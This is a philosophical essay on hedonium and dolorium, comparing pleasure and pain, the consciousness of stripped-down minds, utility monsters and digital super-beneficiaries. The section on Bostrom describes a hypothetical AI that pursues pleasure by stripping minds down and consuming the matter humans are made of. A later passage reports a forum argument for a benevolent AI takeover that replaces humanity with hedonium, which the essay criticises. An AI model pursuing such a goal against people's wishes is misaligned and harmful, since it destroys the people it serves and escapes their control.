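One standard proposal defines the unit of pleasure or pain as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a feeling that the subject can detect. Knutsson doubts that this captures what matters. Suppose one mind can distinguish a thousand steps between comfort and a mild itch, and another can distinguish only ten between comfort and agony. At its worst, the first mind would be counted as having a hundred times as much pain as the second, although most of us would far rather be the first. Hardware optimised for just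 noticeable differences could therefore score highly without producing intense pleasure or pain.

Shulman suggested that H and D are equal if we measure feelings by the choices agents make or by the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. Knutsson replies that counting neurons helps only after we have identified a pleasure and a pain of equal size, which is the original problem. The appeal to choices is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Shulman's argument, because we can observe only the choices of humans and other animals, and he argues that evolution gave them a misleading picture of how pleasure and pain compare.

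A single scale still has some intuitive appeal. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* gives the example of someone eating bread who enjoys the first four slices, feels neutral about the next two and finds any more painful. The eater seems to pass through zero on the way from pleasure to pain. But this example gives us only an order and a zero point, and we could multiply every pain by 20 without changing either. D would then be 20 times as large, and the total in the first row of the table would change from strongly positive to strongly negative.

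Psychologists can't fix the unit just by measuring feelings more carefully. Shriver describes a study by Randy Larsen in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days. On days that outside raters judged to have similar numbers of good and bad events, participants reported more negative feeling than positive. This doesn't by itself show that pain weighs more than pleasure. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that if three units of pleasure are needed to balance one unit of pain, we could equally say that the three units were really one and that we had mislabelled the scale. Shriver replies that this rescaling needs evidence, which is fair, but the original labelling needs evidence too.

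The choice of unit matters even more when H and D are uncertain. Suppose D is equally likely to be ten times H or a tenth of H, and the two substances get equal energy. If we set H at 1, D averages 5.05 and the expected total is negative. If we set D at 1, H averages 5.05 and the expected total is positive, even though the galaxy is the same. We therefore can't infer from "probably about equal" whether the expected total is positive or negative unless some independent unit applies to both feelings.

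### Whether pain counts for more

Someone can accept that H equals D and still give more weight to pain. An early commenter on the post took this view, and so worried more about torture in the far future than about human extinction. If a unit of pain counts w times as much as a unit of pleasure, the future is good only if hedonium gets more than w × D/H times as much energy as dolorium. If w is 10, the first row of the table drops to zero. On Pearce's lexical view, no finite w is high enough, because a single joule of dolorium outweighs any amount of hedonium.

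Shulman proposed to distinguish traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trade-offs they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that people might make different trade-offs either because they value pain differently or because they disagree about how much energy it takes to produce. This is a good reason to keep w and D separate when explaining why people disagree.

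Someone choosing between futures, though, needs only the product w × D/H, which is the number of joules of hedonium that would make up for one joule of dolorium. If we double the unit of pain, D halves and w doubles, so the product stays the same. This avoids the problem of arbitrary units, but it turns Shulman's question into one about values. We can't infer from similarities between two kinds of hardware how much bliss would make up for a given amount of agony, or whether any amount would.

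Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), thinks that Shulman needs to defend his assumption of symmetry and never does. He mentions the Epicurean view that the greatest pleasure is the absence of any disturbance. If that is correct, no experience is better than neutral, and a galaxy of hedonium is no better than a galaxy of rock. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. A contented person who unexpectedly hears a favourite song seems to go from feeling fine to feeling better, although an Epicurean may say that the person was slightly restless all along.

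Vinding also objects to Shulman's remark that great pleasures combined with great pains could be "satisfying on balance". He asks who would be satisfied, since some people in extreme pain say that nothing could compensate for it. The objection is strongest when the pleasure and the pain belong to different minds. A patient who accepts a painful operation for the sake of later happiness experiences that happiness, but a mind in dolorium gets nothing from the pleasure of minds in hedonium. Total utilitarians hold that this makes no difference to the sum. People who think it matters have a reason to reject the sum even if they agree with Shulman about H and D.

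Shulman expects that people who had felt both extreme pleasure and extreme pain would give pain less priority than we do, because they would know how good pleasure can get. Vinding replies that they would also know how bad pain can get, and that most of us have experienced neither extreme. He cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many states of intense bliss but denies that pleasure is a positive good. Vinding adds that we may also have biases that make us want to believe happiness can outweigh suffering, such as a strong evolved drive to go on existing. A few introspective reports can't show much, since people who already hold unusual views about pleasure may be the most likely to write about it. But Vinding is right that evolutionary arguments don't favour one side, because each side can use them to explain away the other's intuitions.

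### Why mediocre pleasures might be the best use of energy

Knutsson points out that H and D measure totals per joule, not intensity, so pain could reach far greater intensities than pleasure even if H and D were equal.

Under the rule used earlier, a mind with a feeling of intensity x takes 1 + x² units of energy, and the most efficient intensity is 1. Suppose that the same rule holds for pain, but that pleasure can't exceed an intensity of 10 while pain can reach 1,000. H and D are still both 0.5, because the most efficient intensity is far below both limits. If pain took only 1 + x²/4 units, the best dolorium would have an intensity of 2 and produce 1 dolor per unit, so a fourfold reduction in the energy needed for intensity would only double D.

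In the potatium argument, Trammell applies this kind of reasoning to robots that spread through space making pleasure. The name probably refers to "muzak and potatoes", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for lives with nothing bad in them and very little good. Suppose the robots have 1,000 units of energy. Reaching a planet takes 1 unit, and making it produce x hedons takes x² more, with a maximum of 10 hedons per planet.

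| Planets within reach | Planets used | Hedons per planet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.95 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

Robots that perfected every planet they used would finish nine, for 90 hedons, and lack the energy to perfect another. They do best by leaving every planet at 10% of its potential if planets are plentiful, but if there are only ten, they have nowhere else to use the energy and so bring each one close to perfection. Trammell's qualification about finite time is similar, because a deadline also limits how many planets the robots can usefully reach.

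The result resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel states this as the claim that for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. His example compares ten billion flourishing humans with a much larger number of simple creatures, such as oysters, that feel only mild pleasure. Parfit's conclusion leaves open whether anyone would have the resources to create the larger population. Under Trammell's assumption about the resources required, a civilisation might be able to create it with the same energy, and a total utilitarian would then have to recommend doing so.

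The argument depends on each increase in intensity requiring more energy than the last. If each increase required less, it would be best to concentrate the energy in a few minds with extreme pleasures. There may also be ways to add pleasure to a mind without raising its intensity. *Experience size* (Trammell 2024) argues that one experience can contain more welfare than another of equal intensity because it is bigger, much as one visual field can be larger than another. If so, engineers could keep the intensity low and enlarge the experience, so potatium need not consist of small minds. This does not settle whether one large mind would hold more welfare than many small ones.

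### Dolorium as a threat

The total amount of pleasure and pain depends not only on how much a joule could produce, but also on how many joules anyone would use to produce them. A commenter using the name Hedonic Treader thought that little energy might go to either, because if civilisations compete for space and resources, those that use their energy for bliss will lose ground to those that use it for growth. Vinding adds that competition might favour minds that suffer intensely, as it seems to have done among animals, because suffering is a strong motive. Shulman's formula doesn't cover such minds, but they would account for most of the total if hedonium and dolorium were rare.

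The commenter also worried that making hedonium would invite threats to make dolorium. Almost nobody wants pain for its own sake, but someone who cares about the total of pleasure minus pain can be blackmailed with it. Suppose hedonists are spending 100 units of energy on hedonium, and a rival threatens to spend 10 on dolorium. If H equals D and pain has no extra weight, carrying out the threat would cancel a tenth of the hedonium's value, so the hedonists would do better to hand over any amount below 10 units. If D were ten times H, or if they gave pain ten times the weight, they would do better to hand over almost everything. Giving in would also encourage further threats, so they have a reason to commit to refusing, though a rival might then carry out a threat or two to be taken seriously.

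Another comment asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be as common as threats of extreme pain. They might be, and when a promise works, someone makes hedonium, whereas nobody makes dolorium when a threat works. Bargaining therefore produces dolorium mainly when it breaks down, which favours the optimists. But if it takes many joules of hedonium to offset a joule of dolorium, even rare breakdowns could outweigh many kept promises.

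## Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that strips minds down to pleasure

Making hedonium would require deciding which parts of a mind pleasure doesn't need. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI making that decision. Its final goal is pleasure, so it builds computronium and uses it to run euphoric minds. To get more pleasure from the same resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't need. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, with no memory, perception, language or executive function (the ability to plan, direct attention and control impulses). It might also save computation by simulating the brain in less detail, looking up the results of common calculations, and letting many minds share most of their hardware.

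The AI uses its own definition of pleasure to decide what minds can do without. These tricks could greatly increase the amount of pleasure if the definition is right, but if it is wrong, the AI might remove whatever made the minds feel good, or feel anything, and would have no reason to notice. The mistake would also harm people. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), a blog post about the book, quotes Bostrom's remark that simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". Bostrom would rather keep one galaxy for humans.

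### Removing the faculties one at a time

Language looks the safest to remove. Babies and rats have none, and few people doubt that they enjoy things. A mind without language could not enjoy a good joke, but the AI could give it other pleasures just as strong.

Memory is harder to judge because the word covers several abilities. People with severe amnesia can enjoy a meal they will soon forget, so pleasure probably doesn't need long-term memory. But it may require holding information for a fraction of a second. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, note the common assumption that people become conscious of a stimulus only several hundred milliseconds after it appears. A single neuron loses a signal much sooner, so the brain needs circuits that loop back on themselves to keep it. An AI that removed all storage might therefore remove consciousness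 too.

Dreams suggest that pleasure doesn't need working senses, since someone asleep can enjoy a dream of flying. But the dreamer still has sensations, and whether the AI could remove those too without losing the pleasure depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a separate feeling, which a massage or a piece of music merely causes, the AI could produce it directly. But if it is a tone that other experiences have, like the warmth of a voice, the AI would have to keep some other experience for the pleasure to belong to.

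Some theories of consciousness give executive function an important role, although it also seems dispensable because people absorbed in a pleasure do little planning. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) describes global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning and decision-making. It is unclear whether a workspace would remain if the AI removed the systems that reason and decide. Higher-order theories link consciousness to the brain's ability to represent its own states, so on those theories the AI would have to keep some self-monitoring.

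All this evidence comes from creatures that lack one or two faculties and keep the rest. An amnesiac can see and talk, and a dreamer has memories. Even if a mind can do without any one faculty, it may not be able to do without all of them at once.

The AI's computational shortcuts also make it less certain that its simulation would be conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, but the AI saves resources by making its simulation less faithful. If consciousness comes in degrees, a coarse simulation might weaken the experience without ending it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are.

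A lookup table replaces a process with its stored result. A calculator can work out 7 × 8, or it can fetch 56 from a list without multiplying. Replacing a few steps of a mind's processing in this way probably wouldn't change the mind. If the AI replaced every step, only a recording of the euphoria would remain, and anyone who thinks experience depends on the process should expect nobody to feel it.

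The AI could save the most hardware by having minds share it. Suppose a euphoric mind takes 100 units of hardware, and a thousand such minds can share 99 of them. The AI then needs 1,099 units instead of 100,000, provided these still count as a thousand minds. Bostrom (2006) asked whether there would be two experiences or one in a simpler case, where two separate brains are in the same conscious state. Bostrom and Shulman answer that two independent runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. This answer doesn't apply to minds that share 99% of their hardware, because they aren't independent.

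### Whether pleasure is a feeling or something we want

Many philosophers have thought that pleasure is a felt quality. If so, a bare circuit might have it, because pleasure would include nothing else in the mind. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) objects that sunbathing, tasting beer and solving a crossword don't seem to share any one feeling. He thinks pleasant sensations are alike in that the people having them want to be having them.

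Wanting a sensation isn't enough to make it a pleasure. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it means the alcohol is working, without enjoying it. The person must therefore want the sensation for its own sake. The desire must also be a response to the actual sensation, since a person can long for a cereal he loved as a child and then find it far too sweet, as Heathwood imagines. On his final definition, a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if its subject wants that very sensation for its own sake at that moment.

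A system without desires therefore can't feel pleasure, however active its reward circuitry is. But by "desire" Heathwood means only favouring something, a sort of mental thumbs up, and he readily attributes desires to rats. A mind could have such a desire without language or plans. On Fred Feldman's rival theory, hedonium would need beliefs. Feldman holds that a sensation is a pleasure if its subject is pleased to be having it, and Heathwood points out that liking something, unlike wanting it, involves believing that it is the case.

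Heathwood's theory also allows for hedonium that many people would doubt was bliss. He argues that if a researcher came to want dizziness for its own sake, dizziness would be pleasant for that researcher. The AI could therefore choose whichever sensation takes the least energy to produce, perhaps a faint tingle, and attach the strongest possible desire to it.

The theory offers some help with the missing unit of pleasure. Heathwood thinks it makes pleasure and pain comparable, since pleasure consists in wanting a sensation and pain in wanting not to have one. This might work within one mind, but we would still need a way to compare the strength of desires in a tingling circuit and in a person.

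Heathwood has to say that a massage is pleasant because people want it to continue, whereas most people would say that they want it to continue because it is pleasant. He accepts this as a drawback of his theory. The rats that Shriver describes are another problem for it, because they seem to enjoy sugar that they no longer try to get. Heathwood could reply that a rat can favour a taste without being moved to seek more of it. But the less favouring has to do with the animal's behaviour, the harder it is to distinguish a circuit that favours its own state from one that is merely in that state.

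If the stripped-down mind feels pleasure, it probably matters morally. Smithies argues in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* that a being has moral status only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. He denies moral status to "Vulcans", imaginary beings who are conscious but have no such feelings, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness is enough. Unlike Vulcans, the stripped-down mind has pleasure and little else. It meets both philosophers' conditions, but only if it is conscious.

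### How little it takes to satisfy a theory of consciousness

Scientists have proposed many processes as the basis of consciousness. For each process, Herzog and colleagues looked for the smallest network of neurons that would have it.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals loop back | Two neurons connected to each other |
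| A loop of perception and action | Two neurons working as a thermostat |
| Synchronised firing | Three connected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable state | Seven neurons |
| Complexity, as Tononi and Edelman measure it | Nine neurons in three clusters |

Hardly anyone believes that these networks are conscious, and adding attention, cognition or more neurons doesn't make them much more convincing candidates. A simple form of attention takes only a few more cells. Cognition isn't enough, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. More neurons aren't enough either, since ten billion in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the theories have identified conditions that are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Henry Shevlin's *Trivial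 Realisation Argument* (2015) similarly argues that many leading theories seem to imply that a computer scientist could easily build a conscious system.

For a neuroscientist, this is a gap to fill. A theory that leaves something out can still help to distinguish conscious patients from unconscious ones, because the patients' brains contain the missing ingredient anyway. But Bostrom's AI looks for the system that satisfies its theory and uses the fewest resources, so it will settle on the kind of system for which the theory has the least support. It might fill a galaxy with nine-neuron networks that feel nothing.

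One response is that small networks are conscious, but only very faintly. Herzog and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether connecting two conscious networks would result in one mind, two, or several that overlap. This is a serious problem for a hedonist who wants to add up pleasure, because the total may depend on the number of minds. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt the literal reading of the theories. They suggest that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity.

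Being unsure of its theory wouldn't be enough to stop the AI from stripping minds down. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for 9.6 billion nine-neuron networks. Suppose the AI sees only a one-in-a-million chance that such networks feel anything, but assumes that if they do, each feels as much pleasure as a euphoric brain. Their expected pleasure is then about 9,600 times that of a single brain. An AI that maximises expected pleasure would build them, although they would almost certainly feel nothing. If it assumed instead that each network could feel at most a ten-thousandth as much as a brain, it would do better to run the brain. So the AI needs good estimates of both whether a tiny system feels anything and how much it could feel.

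### What makes a program happy?

Size alone may not solve the problem. In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) describes a crude attempt at hedonium, a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and endlessly repeats that it is happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would become dolorium, though nothing in the computer had changed. Armstrong thinks this program is no happier than a drawing of a happy face.

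Armstrong thinks symbols get their meaning from a connection with a world. Napoleon at Waterloo can predict what will happen if he orders a charge, and then find out whether he was right. A simulated Napoleon can do the same in a simulated battle. If a brain forms by pure chance and happens to have the same thoughts, there is no battle around it for those thoughts to be about, so Armstrong denies that they have the same meaning.

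Hedonium that passed Armstrong's tests would need a lot of mental machinery. A mind that enjoys a happy memory would have to store and retrieve memories, since otherwise "memory" would be just a label. A mind that expects to become happier would have to be capable of surprise. Yet if a program runs identically a trillion times, its expectations are either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that they are still expectations. He concludes that the result would be more like a population of very happy agents than a substance made of pleasure, and he says he probably wouldn't object to that.

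Readers of Armstrong's post raised two good objections. One was that meaning and feeling may differ. A mind as simple as an animal's might then be as happy as a person, and even if pleasure required a fairly complex mind, that would only limit how densely the AI could pack pleasure into the universe. The other objection imagined a universe filled with human brains under constant reward stimulation. These brains would presumably feel real pleasure while having few other experiences, so it would be odd if they needed rich lives to feel it once they were moved onto a computer. Armstrong replied that if we could lobotomise such people without changing anything, they may in effect be lobotomised already. This suggests that they have lost a great deal, but not that they have stopped feeling pleasure.

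If pleasure is a felt quality, Armstrong's problem may not apply to it. Pearce says that an orgasm isn't about anything, and such a feeling has no meaning to lose. The desires in Heathwood's theory are only about a sensation in the same mind, so they wouldn't need a battlefield either.

But they would have to be desires *for* the sensation, not *against* it. A rat shows the difference by licking at sugar and gaping at something bitter. A stripped-down mind doesn't do anything, so if its circuit is in state 1 rather than state 0, it is hard to say what makes state 1 a desire rather than an aversion. If only behaviour can settle this, there is no answer, but if there is an answer anyway, there is a risk that the AI will get it backwards and make dolorium.

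### What consciousness research can settle

Researchers have identified patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious experience in humans. They can also build artificial systems with a workspace, or with a model of their own attention, and study how they work. Elamrani judges that current systems of this kind are most likely not conscious in the human sense, although some metaphysical views leave room for it. The overview distinguishes functional consciousness, or how a system processes information, from phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to be that system. A hedonist needs to know what a system feels, if anything, and inspecting its processing may not reveal this.

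Integrated information theory proposes to measure a system's consciousness with a number, Φ, for how well the system integrates information. Elamrani describes Φ as non-computable. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to be highly conscious without any of the psychological abilities that go with consciousness.

It also matters whether consciousness requires biology. Saad argues in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that this question is especially important for whether AI could be conscious. If consciousness does require biology, no program on the computronium of Bostrom's AI will feel anything, whichever faculties the AI removes, and it would have to make hedonium out of something alive. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think the material makes no difference. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China using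 radios to play the part of the neurons in a brain, and found it implausible that the whole arrangement would have experiences. A functionalist can reply that it would. Experiments don't easily settle the dispute, since both sides can expect the arrangement to behave the same way.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) opens by claiming that experts don't know, and society won't know, whether advanced AI systems will be conscious. Stripped-down minds are an even harder case, because scientists usually judge whether someone is conscious by what they say or do, and Bostrom's AI has removed language and the ability to act. Stripping down a willing simulated person for an hour, then restoring them and asking how it felt, wouldn't help. They could report the experience only if they had kept their memory during that hour, in which case they wouldn't have been fully stripped down.

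### Should anyone build an AI to make hedonium?

People usually mention hedonium as a reason not to give an AI a simple goal. According to LessWrong, an AI told to maximise happiness might fill the universe with hedonium, and some people take this as evidence that we value more than happiness. But a contributor to the forum has argued that AI should aim for hedonium, because people would want it if they understood it.

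The contributor compares our reluctance to a mistake about money. Someone who sees two piles of banknotes from a distance may choose the larger one without realising that the smaller one consists of hundred-dollar bills. A pile's size is usually a good guide to its value, but not in this case. Similarly, being human normally goes with being conscious, and variety with enjoyment, so we may prefer humans and variety even where they no longer indicate anything good.

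To test this, the contributor compares ten seconds on a beach with five seconds there and five at a waterfall. Every moment is assumed to be equally good, with any refreshment from the change of scene already included. The second option sounds better because we imagine the change as refreshing, and so count the refreshment twice. By the same reasoning, a lifetime of perfect bliss spent staring at a wall would be better than an ordinary happy life.

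People who call hedonium boring often make the mistake of imagining being bored, when nobody in hedonium is bored. But correcting this mistake doesn't refute someone who values variety for its own sake and would still prefer it afterwards.

The contributor also argues more generally that if one future is better than another, some difference between them must make it better. A full description of the conscious experiences in each future supposedly captures every relevant difference, so the better future is the one whose moments have the most value in total. The last step doesn't follow, because a full description would also include which experiences are repeats and what order they come in, and those could affect how good the future is. Adding up value also requires numbers, but the contributor measures the value of a moment by asking which moments we would rather live again, which gives only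 a ranking. We could label three ranked moments 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 100, and the totals would be very different.

In the discussion *What if doing the most good = benevolent AI takeover and human extinction?*, someone replying to a similar proposal says that most people throughout history would be terrified of having everything they care about destroyed and replaced with hedonium. The proposer admitted that the idea went against most of their own values. These reactions are awkward for an argument about what people want. Its defenders can say that the fear comes from further confusions, but if they dismiss every remaining objection that way, nothing could show that they are wrong.

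Even a convinced hedonist has reason not to give an AI this goal yet, since nobody can say with confidence what pleasure is or which systems feel it. Bostrom's earlier argument for putting safety before speed in colonising space also applies, because to a hedonist, a galaxy full of hedonium that feels nothing is as worthless as an empty one. A hedonist should therefore prefer an AI that investigates pleasure before trying to mass-produce it, and that meanwhile keeps people and animals alive, since they are the only beings we have good reason to think can feel it.

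## Utility monsters and digital minds that gain more from resources than humans do

Bostrom's imagined AI kills people because it can get more pleasure out of their matter by putting it to another use. Robert Nozick described the same kind of conflict, without an AI, forty years earlier. In 1974 he imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He complained that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick utility monsters and experience machines* (2019) applies the idea to income: if some people got enough happiness out of what they consume, the rest of us should transfer our incomes to them.

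Suppose Ann and another islander have ten sacks of grain between them. Ann gains 10 units of welfare from her first sack, which keeps her alive, 9 from the second, and so on down to 1 from the tenth. If the other islander is just like her, total welfare is highest, at 80 units, when they take five sacks each. The usual reason utilitarians favour sharing is that goods tend to do the most for people who have the least. Now suppose the other islander is a monster that gains 20 units from every sack, however many it has already had.

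| Ann's sacks | Monster's sacks | Ann's welfare | Monster's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The total is highest when Ann starves. Nozick meant such cases to show that something other than the total must matter, such as a limit on what we may do to one person for the sake of another.

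The monster is unusual because it never gets full and because even its tenth sack does it more good than Ann's first would do her. Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, classifies monsters by how their gains change as they receive more, and the milder kinds are much less alarming. If Ann's monster gained only 5.5 from each sack, she would keep five sacks, because her fifth gives her 6 and a sixth would give her only 5. Barta also imagines giants who get as much out of a pound of food as two tiny humans do, but who eventually have enough. The giants would sometimes get food before the tiny humans, but this isn't very different from giving a tall person a larger dinner.

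### Parfit's doubt that anyone can imagine the monster

Giving a utility monster everything above starvation rations would leave billions of people wretched. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that this could maximise welfare only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as any life we know. Even that figure may be too low, because if four billion people each lost half the value of a good life, the monster would have to gain as much value as two billion good lives contain. Parfit compared the gap between its life and ours to the gap between our best lives and those of contented oysters, if oysters are conscious. He thought it fair to reply that we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and that this casts doubt on the force of the example.

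He also saw some force in a bolder reply. The monster would be something like a god, and if we understood what its life was like, we might become less confident that we have a right to equality with it. Most people, after all, don't think animals have a right to equality with us.

In 1984 Parfit allowed that an impossible case could partly test a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004), he takes the stricter view that we can't test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine.

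Parfit's reply works well against a monster that consumes the whole world's resources, but much less well against the one in Ann's case. With all ten sacks, that monster has a life less than four times as good as the one Ann would have with all ten. Such a life isn't obviously beyond our imagination, and many people would still think it wrong to let Ann starve.

Parfit then described a utility monster that we can imagine, a huge population living the muzak-and-potatoes lives of his Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion excellent lives at 100 units of welfare each contain a trillion units, while two trillion drab lives at 1 unit each contain twice as much. Parfit called this larger population "another Utility Monster" because its greater sum of happiness comes from the number of lives, not the quality of any of them. We know roughly what a drab life is like, and only have to imagine very many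 of them.

He didn't think anyone could face this choice in practice, because the world has limited resources. But he regarded that as a merely technical obstacle, which different assumptions about resources would remove. Minds that needed very few resources might partly remove it.

### Chappell's monster in agony

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) argues that Nozick's case is distinctive because one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined. People may dislike the case because it demands so much sacrifice or seems to violate someone's rights, but those complaints apply to many other examples. He therefore looks for a case in which it seems acceptable for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

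He doubts that happiness will provide one, because there may be a limit to how well a single life can go. Making the life longer doesn't clearly help. Someone with fifty good years left would be foolish to trade them for a coin toss between a hundred good years and instant death. If so, the second fifty years are worth less than the first, perhaps because people can finish their most important projects within a normal lifespan.

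Suffering is different, since it seems to keep getting worse the more of it there is. Chappell imagines an immortal being in constant agony, and someone with a pile of unowned resources to distribute. Anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this "negative utility monster" a year of torture. Utilitarianism implies that it should get the whole pile, and that seems right, even though many other people could have used some of it.

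Chappell then considers a harder case, in which the resources belong to people who will die without them and humanity has only a few years left anyway. He grants that it is much less obvious that everyone should give up those years to relieve the monster. He still finds that conclusion defensible, because the monster's only disadvantage is that we happened to start out with the things it needs.

Chappell offers two possible explanations for why Nozick's happy monster seems so much worse than the one in agony. People may be imagining a creature with an ordinary limit on its happiness, and correctly judging that the world shouldn't starve for it. Or they may be prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and so give more weight to helping the monster in agony, the worst-off being in existence, than to helping one that is already doing well.

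If the prioritarian explanation is right, it gives utilitarians only limited help. They deny that benefits to the badly off matter more in themselves, so their theory still conflicts with what most people think about the happy monster. Chappell argues that this conflict is old and familiar. Prioritarians may also face a monster of their own, someone so badly off that the slightest relief for them justifies great harm to everyone else.

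For digital minds, the contrast between the two monsters suggests that we should worry more about a mind in agony than about a happy one. A prioritarian could accept a very strong duty to relieve the agony and only a weak duty to make the happy mind happier, even if both minds would gain the same amount of welfare.

### Living cheaply and living fast

Parfit quotes a writer named Mackay who compared sentient beings to boilers. An engineer chooses the boiler that gets the most steam out of the coal, and Mackay wrote that justice likewise favors the beings that get the most happiness out of resources. Parfit suggests that one could call this a grotesque distortion of morality. But anyone who cares about welfare and has limited resources must take some account of who benefits most from them, and that might turn out to be computers rather than humans.

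In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some digital minds would probably gain more from resources than humans do. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources a "super-beneficiary", because they find "monster" an insulting name for a being that may simply have great needs or a very good life. They treat super-patients, whose interests count for more without being any stronger, as a separate and more controversial possibility. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and could matter at least as much as a human does, and they describe nine ways in which digital minds might gain more from resources than we do, including making minds much larger or smaller than ours.

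They also don't think that rejecting utilitarianism removes the problem. Someone who would never take Ann's grain may still have to decide who should receive state aid, or natural resources that nobody owns. A being that benefits far more could have the stronger claim, and humans would then get less without anyone violating their rights.

The most widely relevant path is a low cost of living. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. Such a mind could live in a virtual house and wouldn't need medicine or protection from the weather. In their illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold difference. This path requires only that digital minds matter and that resources are scarce, so it doesn't depend on any particular theory of welfare.

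Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), complains that Shulman and Bostrom offer hardly any evidence that digital minds would be cheap to run. But the claim doesn't require computers to be more energy-efficient than brains. A brain uses about 20 watts, while the average person's share of the world's energy use is more than 2,000 watts, mostly for things like heating, transport and industry. A digital mind that ran on 20 watts and needed none of those things would use about a hundred times less energy than a person. However, nobody has shown that a computer can run a humanlike mind on 20 watts.

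Speed is another possible advantage. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times as fast as we do. They argue that if such a mind lives through a thousand years in one calendar year, we should count a thousand years of welfare. At first, they expect a mind running twice as fast to need about twice as much hardware. Near the limits of the technology, each further increase in speed would cost more.

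These two advantages multiply only if the extra speed takes no extra resources. Suppose that a year of human life uses 100 units of resources, and that a digital mind at human speed uses 1 unit a year. If the digital mind ran a thousand times faster and still used 1 unit a year, it would get 100,000 times as much life as a human out of the same resources.

| Mind | Cost per calendar year | Years lived per calendar year | Years lived per 100 units |
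|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Digital mind at human speed | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| At 1,000 times human speed, if the extra speed were free | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| At 1,000 times human speed, with cost in proportion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| At 2,000 times human speed, if the last doubling quadruples the cost | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50 |

If running a mind faster uses proportionally more resources, a digital mind's efficiency comes entirely from needing few resources for each subjective year. Speed lets one individual keep benefiting from additional resources. A human who receives 1,000 units in a year can't use them to live ten years within that year. A fast digital mind can turn all 1,000 units into subjective life, and it gets a hundred times as much life from each unit as a human does. It therefore closely resembles Nozick's utility monster, since every 100 units it takes from a human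 deprives that person of a year of life and gives the mind a hundred subjective years.

Both hedonists and preference theorists can accept this path if they measure welfare by experienced time. The gains also go to a mind that already exists, so they count even on a person-affecting view. The most doubtful assumption is that more years bring proportionally more welfare. If Chappell is right about the coin toss, a thousand-year life isn't worth twenty times as much as a fifty-year one. Someone who agreed with him would do better to run twenty minds for fifty years each than one mind for a thousand.

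### More pleasure, and stronger pleasure

Evolution made human pleasure scarce. We enjoy food mostly when we are hungry, we get used to nice things, and not everyone can enjoy having the highest status. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could leave such limits out of a digital mind, so that it would spend far more time in pleasurable states that humans reach only occasionally. They call this "hedonic skew". Engineers might improve human lives too, but operating on a living brain is harder than designing a new mind, and a radical enough change might destroy the person it was meant to benefit.

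Skew in how pleasure is spread over time matters on any theory that counts pleasure as good. If someone spends a tenth of the time at a pleasure level of 10 and the rest at 1, their average is 1.9. A mind permanently at 10 does about five times as well, but greater skew cannot raise it above 10.

Mathers questions whether a mind that never tired of a pleasure could function, since it might get stuck repeating the same experience. This need not be a problem for hedonists, as long as something else keeps the mind running. But on some objective list theories, the best lives contain a balance of different goods, and a mind that never gets bored with one good has little reason to seek the others.

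Shulman and Bostrom use "hedonic range" for the possibility that some minds could feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Part of their case is Shulman's 2012 argument that natural selection favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Engineered minds might feel pleasures as good as the worst pains are bad. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* says more generally that it would be surprising if the best human pleasures were the best possible.

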